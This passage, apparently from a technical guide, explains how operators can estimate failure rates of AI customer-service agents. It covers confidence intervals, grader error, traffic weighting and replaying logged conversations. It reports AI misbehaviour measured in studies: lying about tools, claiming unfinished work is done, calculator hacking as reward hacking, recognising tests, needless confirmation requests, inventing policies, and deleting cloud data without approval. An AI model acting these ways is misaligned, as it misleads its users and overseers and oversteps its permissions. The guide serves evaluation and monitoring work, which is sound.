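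Lin and colleagues also checked their tests by planting faults. They made eight copies of the airline's agent and eight of the shop's, and changed one passage of the policy in each copy. Their tests detected all eight faults in the airline's agent and four of the eight in the shop's. AgentEval's much smaller sets of tests detected five in the airline's and two in the shop's. Both methods, and a third that simply asked a model for boundary tests, missed the same four faults in the shop's agent. All three used the same exploratory conversations, which may have left them with the same gaps.

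Planted faults and counts of written rules cannot measure how well the tests cover situations the policy doesn't address. For example, both methods miss the customer whose flight has already left, unless someone thinks of that case or a generated conversation happens to include it.

### Why a search does not give a failure rate

All these methods produce a different mix of situations from the one real customers bring, and a search for failures is designed to find difficult ones. GPT-5.4 failed 43.8% of the time with the evolved telecom persona, compared with 18.5% with the ordinary simulated customer. If real customers brought the same tasks, and 2% of them behaved like the evolved persona and the rest like the ordinary one, the overall failure rate would be 19.0%. If the share were 40%, the rate would be 28.6%. The search doesn't measure the real share, but an operator that did could reweight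 the results.

The frequencies Bloom reports have the same limitation, because they describe scenarios a model generated. A search that finds no failures doesn't set an upper limit on the real rate, because the auditor may never have tried the requests that cause them. A trial that found no failures in randomly drawn conversations would set such a limit.

A single confirmed failure can still justify a repair. If the agent cancels a 25-hour-old booking free of charge even once, the airline knows its cancellation tool doesn't enforce the limit, and it can add a check before finding out how often customers ask for this.

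## Calculating a failure rate from test results

Suppose an airline checks 1,000 of its agent's conversations, chosen at random. In 50 of them, a customer asks to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's rules forbid, and the agent agrees in five. If the agent sends ten replies per conversation, it failed in 0.05% of its replies, 0.5% of its conversations, or 10% of the conversations where it could have broken this rule.

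### Choosing the denominator

The rate per conversation measures how widely the fault affects the airline's customers. The rate per opportunity measures how reliably the agent keeps the rule, and it stays the same if fewer customers ask. The rate per reply is the least useful, because an agent can lower it by sending more harmless replies. Replies are also poor units for statistics. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that an agent's steps are not independent trials, because each one depends on the earlier context.

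A published failure rate can change a great deal depending on whether it counts failed checks or conversations with at least one failed check. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, scores the same replies both ways. GPT-5.4 failed 43.5% of the individual checks, but 73.4% of its conversations contained at least one failure.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents on 213 invented calls to an airline, a healthcare employer's HR department and an IT help desk, with five runs of each. A grading model found at least one policy violation in 61% of conversations. Common violations were changing a record without the caller's permission and making up a policy.

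One of these agents, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, broke a policy in 48% of its calls. But more than a third of its calls failed to finish, mostly because it stopped responding, and an agent that stops responding early has little chance to break a policy. Among the calls it completed, the rate was 63%. The agent with the lowest overall rate, built on GPT-5.4, broke a policy in 28% of its calls and completed only 66% of its calls. Even if all its violations occurred in completed calls, its rate among those calls would be about 42%, still lower than the Haiku agent's.

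An operator should report the share of unfinished calls next to the failure rate. The rate for completed calls isn't necessarily the more accurate figure, because the calls an agent completes may be the easier ones.

### When the test finds no failures

If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent conversations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

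(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

After 1,000 conversations without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But an agent that fails in 0.3% of conversations, or about 3,000 in a million, still has a 5% chance of passing this test. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

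A test with no failures provides little evidence about rare faults. Kaur illustrates this with a test of 520 prompts, used to check whether a new version has halved the failure rate. If the old rate was 1%, a result with no failures is about 14 times as likely with the improved version as with the old one. If the old rate was 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely.

The limit is also valid only if the operator runs the test once. Suppose the operator instead revises the agent after every failed test and stops at the first test with no failures. If five versions all have a true failure rate of 0.3%, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them completes 1,000 new conversations without a failure.

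The choice of denominator matters here too. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company that employs most of them. Clinicians read 600 real conversations chosen at random and found signs of suicide risk or self-harm in six. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six, so the upper limit on this failure is 0.5% of all conversations. But Ash could have failed in this way only in those six conversations, and six successes in six opportunities are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. A larger audit covered 20,000 conversations, of which clinicians read only those that automated checks had flagged. They found three conversations about self-harm in which Ash had offered no crisis resources.

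### When the test finds some failures

If k of n conversations fail, the operator can calculate an exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would. Both are quantiles of the beta distribution, which ordinary spreadsheets can compute:

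lower limit = B(0.025; k, n − k + 1)

upper limit = B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

Here B(x; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has a share x of its probability.

Many textbooks give a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, but when failures are rare, it contains the true rate much less often than it should. For that reason, *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) rejects it for certifying software that controls machines. The table compares the two intervals for 1,000 conversations.

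| Failures | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% | −0.10% to 0.30% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.06% to 0.87% | −0.04% to 0.64% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.48% to 1.83% | 0.38% to 1.62% |

If 1,000 test conversations contain no failures, the normal approximation gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though the test can't prove that the agent never fails.

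The exact interval is wide too. An operator that sees three failures in 1,000 conversations can't tell whether the true rate is 1 in 1,500 or 1 in 120. One failure in 1,000 from a new version would not be good evidence of an improvement, because the two intervals mostly overlap.

### Repeated runs of one scenario

These formulas assume that the conversations are independent, but test conversations often aren't. An operator might write 100 scenarios and run each ten times. If the agent mishandles one scenario in the first run, it will probably mishandle it in some of the others, so the later runs add less information than new scenarios would. The effective sample size is:

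effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of conversations, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. If ρ is 0, the test is equivalent to 1,000 independent conversations. If ρ is 1, every run of a scenario ends the same way, so the test is equivalent to only 100. With ρ = 0.5, it is equivalent to 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182, and the upper limit after a test with no failures is about 1.6% instead of 0.3%.

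More runs can't make up for this. With ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of runs of the same 100 scenarios would estimate the failure rate no more precisely than 200 independent conversations would.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each research or reasoning question and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77. In the voice tests of Bogavelli and colleagues, the correlation for keeping to policies and facts was lower, between about 0.17 and 0.42 depending on the agent and how it was calculated. Their 1,065 conversations per agent therefore give about as much information on this measure as 400 to 630 independent ones.

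An operator estimating an overall failure rate from a fixed number of runs should test more scenarios rather than repeat each one more often. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, where differences between tasks account for five times as much variance as differences between runs of the same task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. Repeated runs are still needed for measures of consistency such as pass^k.

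An operator can't calculate the correlation ρ from a test with no failures, because the results are all the same. It can use a value from an earlier test, or it can count each scenario as a single trial. If none of 100 scenarios produced a failure in any of its runs, the failure rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, whatever ρ is. This limit is cautious, but it holds only if the scenarios are independent of each other. Forty versions of the same request to cancel after 25 hours are not independent.

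### Errors by the grader

When failures are rare, even a good grader can badly distort the rate. The grader's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of failed conversations that it flags. Its *specificity*, c, is the share of good conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of good conversations. In 100,000 conversations, the approximate results would be:

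| | Failed conversations | Good conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 500 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,400 | 99,410 |

The grader's flags give a failure rate of 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the flagged conversations actually failed. This happens because good conversations far outnumber failed ones, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces most of the flags.

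The grading model in the audit of Ash had the same problem. It checked the 600 conversations for signs of suicide risk and self-harm and caught all 6 cases, but it also wrongly flagged 5 of the other 594, so only 6 of its 11 flags were correct.

Actual graders may be less accurate than the one in the example. According to *CompliBench* (2026), models that check conversations against written rules both flag compliant replies and miss real violations. Having the same model grade a reply several times helps little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

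If the operator knows s and c, it can correct the reported rate. The reported rate q consists of real failures that the grader caught and good conversations that it wrongly flagged:

q = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Solving for the true rate p gives:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0059 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders, estimating s and c from examples with known correct labels.

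The formula works well when failures are common but is often unreliable when they are rare. With the same agent and grader, a test of 1,000 conversations would produce about six flags on average, five of them false alarms. Nearly half of such tests would produce five flags or fewer, making the corrected rate zero or negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to measure how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, sets negative results to zero. Zero is a reasonable estimate in such cases, but it isn't evidence that nothing failed.

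The correction also requires knowing the specificity very precisely. If the true specificity were 99.6% instead of 99.5%, the same reported rate of 0.59% would mean a failure rate of 0.21%, twice as high. If it were 99.4%, the calculated rate would be negative. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would require labeling about 19,000 good conversations. The 594 in the Ash audit leave it anywhere between 98.1% and 99.7%. Sensitivity is hard to measure because testing it requires real failures. With only six, the true sensitivity of Ash's grader could be as low as 54%.

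When a grader flags nearly the same share of good and failed conversations, s + c − 1 is almost zero and the corrected rate becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If the grader flags nothing, no formula can recover the failure rate from its results. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. In a later set of 220 conversations, the grading model noted a suspected bug in 125, but the software that gave the verdict ignored these notes and failed a conversation only for a crash, a missing reply or a violated fixed check.

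Sensitivity and specificity may also differ between agents, or between tests and real traffic. Zhang and colleagues note that the faults their check was worst at catching were unusually common in their tests, so it would probably catch a larger share of faults in ordinary use.

At low failure rates, having people read every flagged conversation is often better than relying on the formula. In the example, they would read 590 conversations and confirm 90 failures, which removes the false alarms without requiring the specificity. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the true total of 100. The number of missed failures is still uncertain, because the sensitivity is uncertain. Even if people also read 1,000 unflagged conversations and found no failures, up to 0.3% of the unflagged conversations could still be failures, three times the true rate for the whole set.

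Human labels can also be wrong, even when the policy is clear. Two people independently labelled 80 of the coffee agent's conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 conversations that both flagged. Most of the disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed.

### Weighting by real traffic

An operator that knows how common each situation is in real traffic can reweight its test results to get an overall failure rate:

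p = Σᵢ wᵢ · pᵢ

Here wᵢ is situation i's share of real conversations and pᵢ is the failure rate in that situation. Suppose an airline has tested four kinds of request equally often, with these invented results:

| Situation | Failure rate in tests | Share of real traffic | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a booking | 0.1% | 80% | 0.08% |
| Ordinary change or cancellation | 1% | 18% | 0.18% |
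| Cancellation close to the 24-hour limit | 10% | 1.95% | 0.195% |
| Cancellation after the flight has left | 20% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

The agent failed 7.8% of the tests, but the weighted rate is about 0.47%. The weights also help the airline decide what to fix. The agent fails most often on requests to cancel a departed flight, but cancellations close to the 24-hour limit cause almost 20 times as many failures in real traffic.

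Common situations need many tests even when the agent seems to handle them well. If the airline had tried 250 questions about bookings and seen no failures, the true failure rate for them could still be as high as 1.2%. Because bookings make up 80% of traffic, that rate would contribute 0.95 percentage points to the overall rate, twice the entire estimate. An operator that uses nearly all its tests on difficult requests may therefore get a poor estimate of the overall rate.

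Weighting can also change which agent looks better. Bogavelli and colleagues gave their three kinds of call equal weight. On their combined measure of accuracy, which requires a completed task, faithful statements and correct speech, an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash passed 49.0% of calls and GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed 46.7%. The Gemini agent led on airline calls, 65.6% to 42.4%, but GPT-Realtime-1.5 led on IT calls, 62.8% to 44.0%. The average is therefore little help to an airline or an IT help desk, which should choose different agents.

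If the operator doesn't know the mix at all, it can say only that the overall rate lies between the lowest and highest rates for individual situations. In the example, that is between 0.1% and 20%, before allowing for sampling error. The operator can still conclude that one agent is better than another if the first fails less often in every situation.

Partial knowledge narrows the range of possible failure rates. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives an example from ordinary software in which a fault can occur only for inputs that make up 0.57% of normal use. The failure rate therefore can't exceed 0.57%, even if nobody knows how often those inputs trigger the fault. Similarly, if the airline's four situations covered only 98% of its conversations, the rest could add anything from 0 to 2 percentage points. The overall rate would then lie between about 0.46% and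 2.46%, and the untested conversations could account for most of it.

The airline can estimate how often each situation occurs by sorting a random sample of real conversations, but this works poorly for rare situations. If requests to cancel a departed flight make up 0.05% of conversations, a sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing none.

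## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real conversations

To turn test results into an overall failure rate, an operator has to know how often each situation occurs in real traffic. It doesn't need to know this if it uses real conversations as the tests. An airline that wants to put a new model behind its agent already has logs of conversations with the old one. If it samples these logs at random, cancellations close to the 24-hour limit will turn up about as often as customers ask for them.

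In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI, calling it *deployment simulation*. They used conversations with one version of ChatGPT to forecast how often the next version would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

### The five steps

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
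2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real one.
3. Have an automated auditor search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix the graders' instructions. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

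Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate of misbehaviour when model X responds to conversations that users had with model Y. To make the forecast, they assume that this rate is close to r(X), the rate once X has its own users.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Language-model graders checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine included lying about tools, claiming to have finished work that wasn't done, and asking for needless confirmation.

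The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's. The other used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave, which cover only disallowed content. To turn a model's score on these prompts into a rate, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of content to the results of three earlier models, which is very little data.

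### How good the forecasts were

Among the kinds of misbehaviour that the challenging prompts also covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts did so for 7 (54%). Across all kinds of misbehaviour, including those without challenging prompts, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

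The gap between 92% and 54% is based on only 13 changes. Only four of them involve GPT-5.4, and the researchers analysed the other nine after the real rates were known. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were about extremist content. No model had failed on those prompts, so the forecast was no change each time. Without extremist content, the simulation is right on 9 out of 10 changes and the challenging prompts on 7.

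Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs. This overstates how good the forecasts are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the prediction.

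The size of the errors is more useful to an operator. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so if the forecast were 10 per 100,000 replies, the real rate would typically be about 7 or 15. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
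|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that false statements of fact would fall by half, but they rose.

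Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. The researchers scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the real count, K cases in N replies:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The simulation had a lower, and therefore better, score than the no-change assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well 66% of the time (p = 0.66). The average depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation's better score on lying about tools and its worse score on false facts nearly cancel out, and most of the remaining difference comes from its worse score on calculator hacking.

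Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on rates that changed more. Its forecast was closer than the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Splitting the rates this way favours the simulation, because the no-change assumption is by definition off by at least that factor in the first group. An operator also can't know in advance which rates will change. If a replay predicts a large change, the operator should investigate it, but a small predicted change may just be simulation error.

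The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they corrected two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either simpler method. The April forecasts beat the challenging prompts with p = 0.047, but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because of the late corrections.

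### The calculator-hacking miss

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that training rewards but its developers didn't want.

Williams and colleagues ran the auditor from step 3 on simulated conversations after GPT-5.1's release and concluded that it would have found calculator hacking beforehand. The old conversations did not need to contain examples of the behaviour, because the new model produced it itself. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

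The audit of about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that probably no new kind occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. At that rate they would expect 20 cases, and they assume that the auditor finds any kind of misbehaviour with at least ten cases. They did not measure how often it misses misbehaviour that common.

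The simulation was much worse at predicting how often calculator hacking would occur. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so the simulation forecast a decrease when the rate in fact increased.

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users bring different conversations to the new model. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again after release. The total error is the product of two ratios:

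r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

In the first ratio on the right, only the conversations differ, so it measures the effect of different traffic. In the second, the model and the traffic stay the same, so it measures the effect of the environment. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below, the errors partly cancel.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have lowered the forecast for calculator hacking by a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the one that serves real users. They have since fixed this.

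An operator can check its replay environment before a release by having its *current* agent answer old conversations again. If an airline's agent invents a rule in 0.3% of logged replies but only 0.1% of replayed ones, something in the replay is wrong. The operator could compensate by tripling the forecast for the new agent, but finding the cause is safer. A correction of this kind would have improved only four of the nine GPT-5.4 forecasts for which the study gives the necessary figures. One of the four was harassment, where it would have raised the forecast from 36.5 to about 54 per 100,000, closer to the real rate of 63.4.

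Changes in traffic caused smaller errors but are harder to remove. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to ChatGPT's system prompt during those weeks may explain some of this variation. The researchers had sampled from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but now think recent conversations alone might have worked better.

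### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to OpenAI, it has already influenced the results of some tests of models' behaviour.

Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. First, another copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test or real traffic. Second, a monitor searched the model's reasoning for explicit remarks about being in an alignment test. Third, a monitor looked for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

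| Measure | Ordinary tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Detector judges the conversation to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The replayed conversations resembled real traffic. The detector classified 5.1% of them as tests, and all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates. The detector identified ordinary tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified as tests were mostly from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

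The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* concludes that a model doesn't realise it is being tested in a replay. The figures support only the narrower claim that replays look no more like tests than real conversations do. The study didn't include customer-service tests, but simulated customers who politely supply their full name, email address and order number in the first message could also reveal that a conversation is a test.

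A replay can look artificial once an agent uses tools. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant noted that models often mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in real use as well as in simulations. Newer models also mention it more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a replay of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The low figures for GPT-5.2 may therefore not hold for current models.

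### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a conversation with an agent is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's tools read and change things outside the conversation. When an airline's new agent answers an old request to cancel a flight, the booking may have changed since the request was made. The replay also mustn't cancel any real bookings.

Williams and colleagues worked on this problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using about 120,000 tasks from the company's own employees. A second model played the tools and made up their responses. It had four kinds of help:

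- **The original conversation.** If the new agent makes the same tool call as the old one, it can get the same result, including any error.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run commands on this copy and return the actual output.
- **A database of past tool calls and responses.** This shows what a particular tool's answers usually look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look things up but can't change them.

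The researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, so this score may partly reflect tuning to one judge. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and newer models as the agent, the judge picked the simulated version only about 42% of the time.

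A replay can pass as real and still produce the wrong failure rates, so it is more important to check that a model misbehaves as often in the replay as it did in real use. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's rates in the replayed coding tasks matched its real ones approximately within the margin of error.

### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside auditors usually can't see a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the study with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people in those conversations had agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of the conversations.

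Forecasts from WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, versus 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. In comparisons of two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified the one that misbehaved less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The correlation between estimated and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The replay also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the WildChat conversations are older than that model.

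WildChat works poorly for predicting misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks. Errors for the six kinds most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming unfinished work is done, were about 37 times as large as for the others. This is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Auditors also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which the graders in the main study used to detect misalignment. When graders couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for those kinds of misbehaviour in WildChat rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a similar small increase on average, but errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader that sees only the reply can't tell whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty that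 the reply left out.

A public collection lets anyone run different companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll did so with 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to judge 10,000 replies from each. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Petri is meant to find serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, while WildChat consists mostly of ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect common faults, such as made-up facts. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

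WildChat is of little use to an airline because its users weren't writing to one. The airline could use it to compare the general behavior of two models before choosing one, but not to predict how often either would break the rule on basic economy tickets.

### Checking forecasts after release

If a developer publishes a forecast before release and the real rates afterward, others can check the forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included such forecasts. For example, it estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would be potential harassment before any other safeguards acted on them. OpenAI described the method as still experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

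By the time of the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could no longer compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. It promised to prioritize such checks in future. An operator can avoid this problem by saving the sampled conversations, the model settings and the graders' instructions with each forecast. If it later improves a grader, it can regrade the old replies with the improved grader before making the comparison.

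The same system card reports a more successful forecast, in which a replay of coding tasks predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI's staff began to use the model, monitoring showed increases of similar size. The replay for GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, predicted that the rate would fall. On the same 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The gap was about as large among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness, so the awareness Astra expressed doesn't explain the improvement. OpenAI treats these results as evidence about internal use rather than a direct measure of how Astra behaves for customers.

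Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to test how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour. So far, only OpenAI appears to have published forecasts of this kind. It also chose the graders and holds the private data needed to check the forecasts.

### Replaying a company's own conversations

The accuracy figures for ChatGPT don't apply directly to a customer-service agent. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts and traffic from other companies' software, through which many operators use OpenAI's models. They also left out conversations with attached files and those of users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. The 20 kinds of misbehaviour didn't include breaking an operator's policy.

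The method should transfer well, because operators control most of what is needed to use it. An airline could replay old conversations to test a new model, a rewritten system prompt or an extra check in code. It should run the current agent and the new one on the same conversations, so that errors affecting both equally don't change which one looks better. The replay should also include every check and filter used in customers' conversations.

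Simulating an airline's tools is probably easier than simulating a programmer's computer. If the airline keeps a dated copy of the bookings, the agent can look up and change records in that copy. The clock must also show the time of the original conversation, or every booking would appear more than 24 hours old. Removing personal details can also cause errors. OpenAI suspected that doing so made graders report invented facts where there were none. If an airline replaces names and booking numbers in the conversation, it has to make the same replacements in the copied records.

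Regenerating a single reply is a bigger limitation for customer service than it may be for ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments, but a customer-service agent can make a mistake in one message that causes harm in the next. In the Denver example, the old agent guessed that the customer meant the March flight. A replay that starts after that guess tests whether the new agent can recover from it, and may count a wrong cancellation against an agent that would have asked which flight she meant. A replay that starts before the guess ends after one reply, so it can't show whether the customer would have corrected the agent. To see the rest, the airline would need to simulate the customer, whose replies would differ from a real customer's.

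The method also gives a failure rate per reply rather than per conversation. If conversations average ten replies, the rate per conversation can be up to ten times as high.

An operator usually has far fewer conversations than OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. An airline with 20,000 logged replies would expect to see two cases of a failure that occurs in 1 in 10,000, too few to tell whether a new model has halved the rate. If the airline rents a model whose maker keeps the reasoning private, it may also have to rely on graders that don't see that reasoning.

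Old conversations can't show how customers will use something new. Suppose the airline lets its agent pay refunds for the first time. In the logs, customers who asked for a refund were told to phone, and many others probably knew not to ask. A replay could show how the new agent answers the requests customers made, but not the ones they will start making once they hear that the agent can pay refunds. The airline needs written tests and simulated customers to cover those new requests, followed by a release to a small share of its customers. It could then replay the logs from that release before the next change.

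## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Replaying old conversations can't measure a failure that occurs once in a million replies unless the operator has many millions of them. A smaller test would probably find no failures, which gives only an upper limit on the rate of about 3/n, where n is the number of replies tested. Researchers have developed ways to estimate such rates from far fewer conversations. Some methods extrapolate from the requests that come closest to causing a failure. Others alter the requests or the model so that failures become common, then adjust for the change to estimate the original rate.

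### Some requests are much riskier than others

A model can answer the same request differently each time. If an agent wrongly cancels a departed flight in 0.3% of its replies to a certain message, that message has an *elicitation probability* of 0.3%. A tester who tried the message once would almost certainly see a correct reply.

These probabilities differ enormously, even between requests that mean the same thing. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. One request had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of getting a harmful reply from Phi-4, a small open model, and its riskiest rewording raised that chance to 1.5 in 1,000. Most of an agent's failures may therefore come from a few requests that its tests don't include.

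Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest requests in a test to forecast how risky the worst request in a much larger set will be. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to them:

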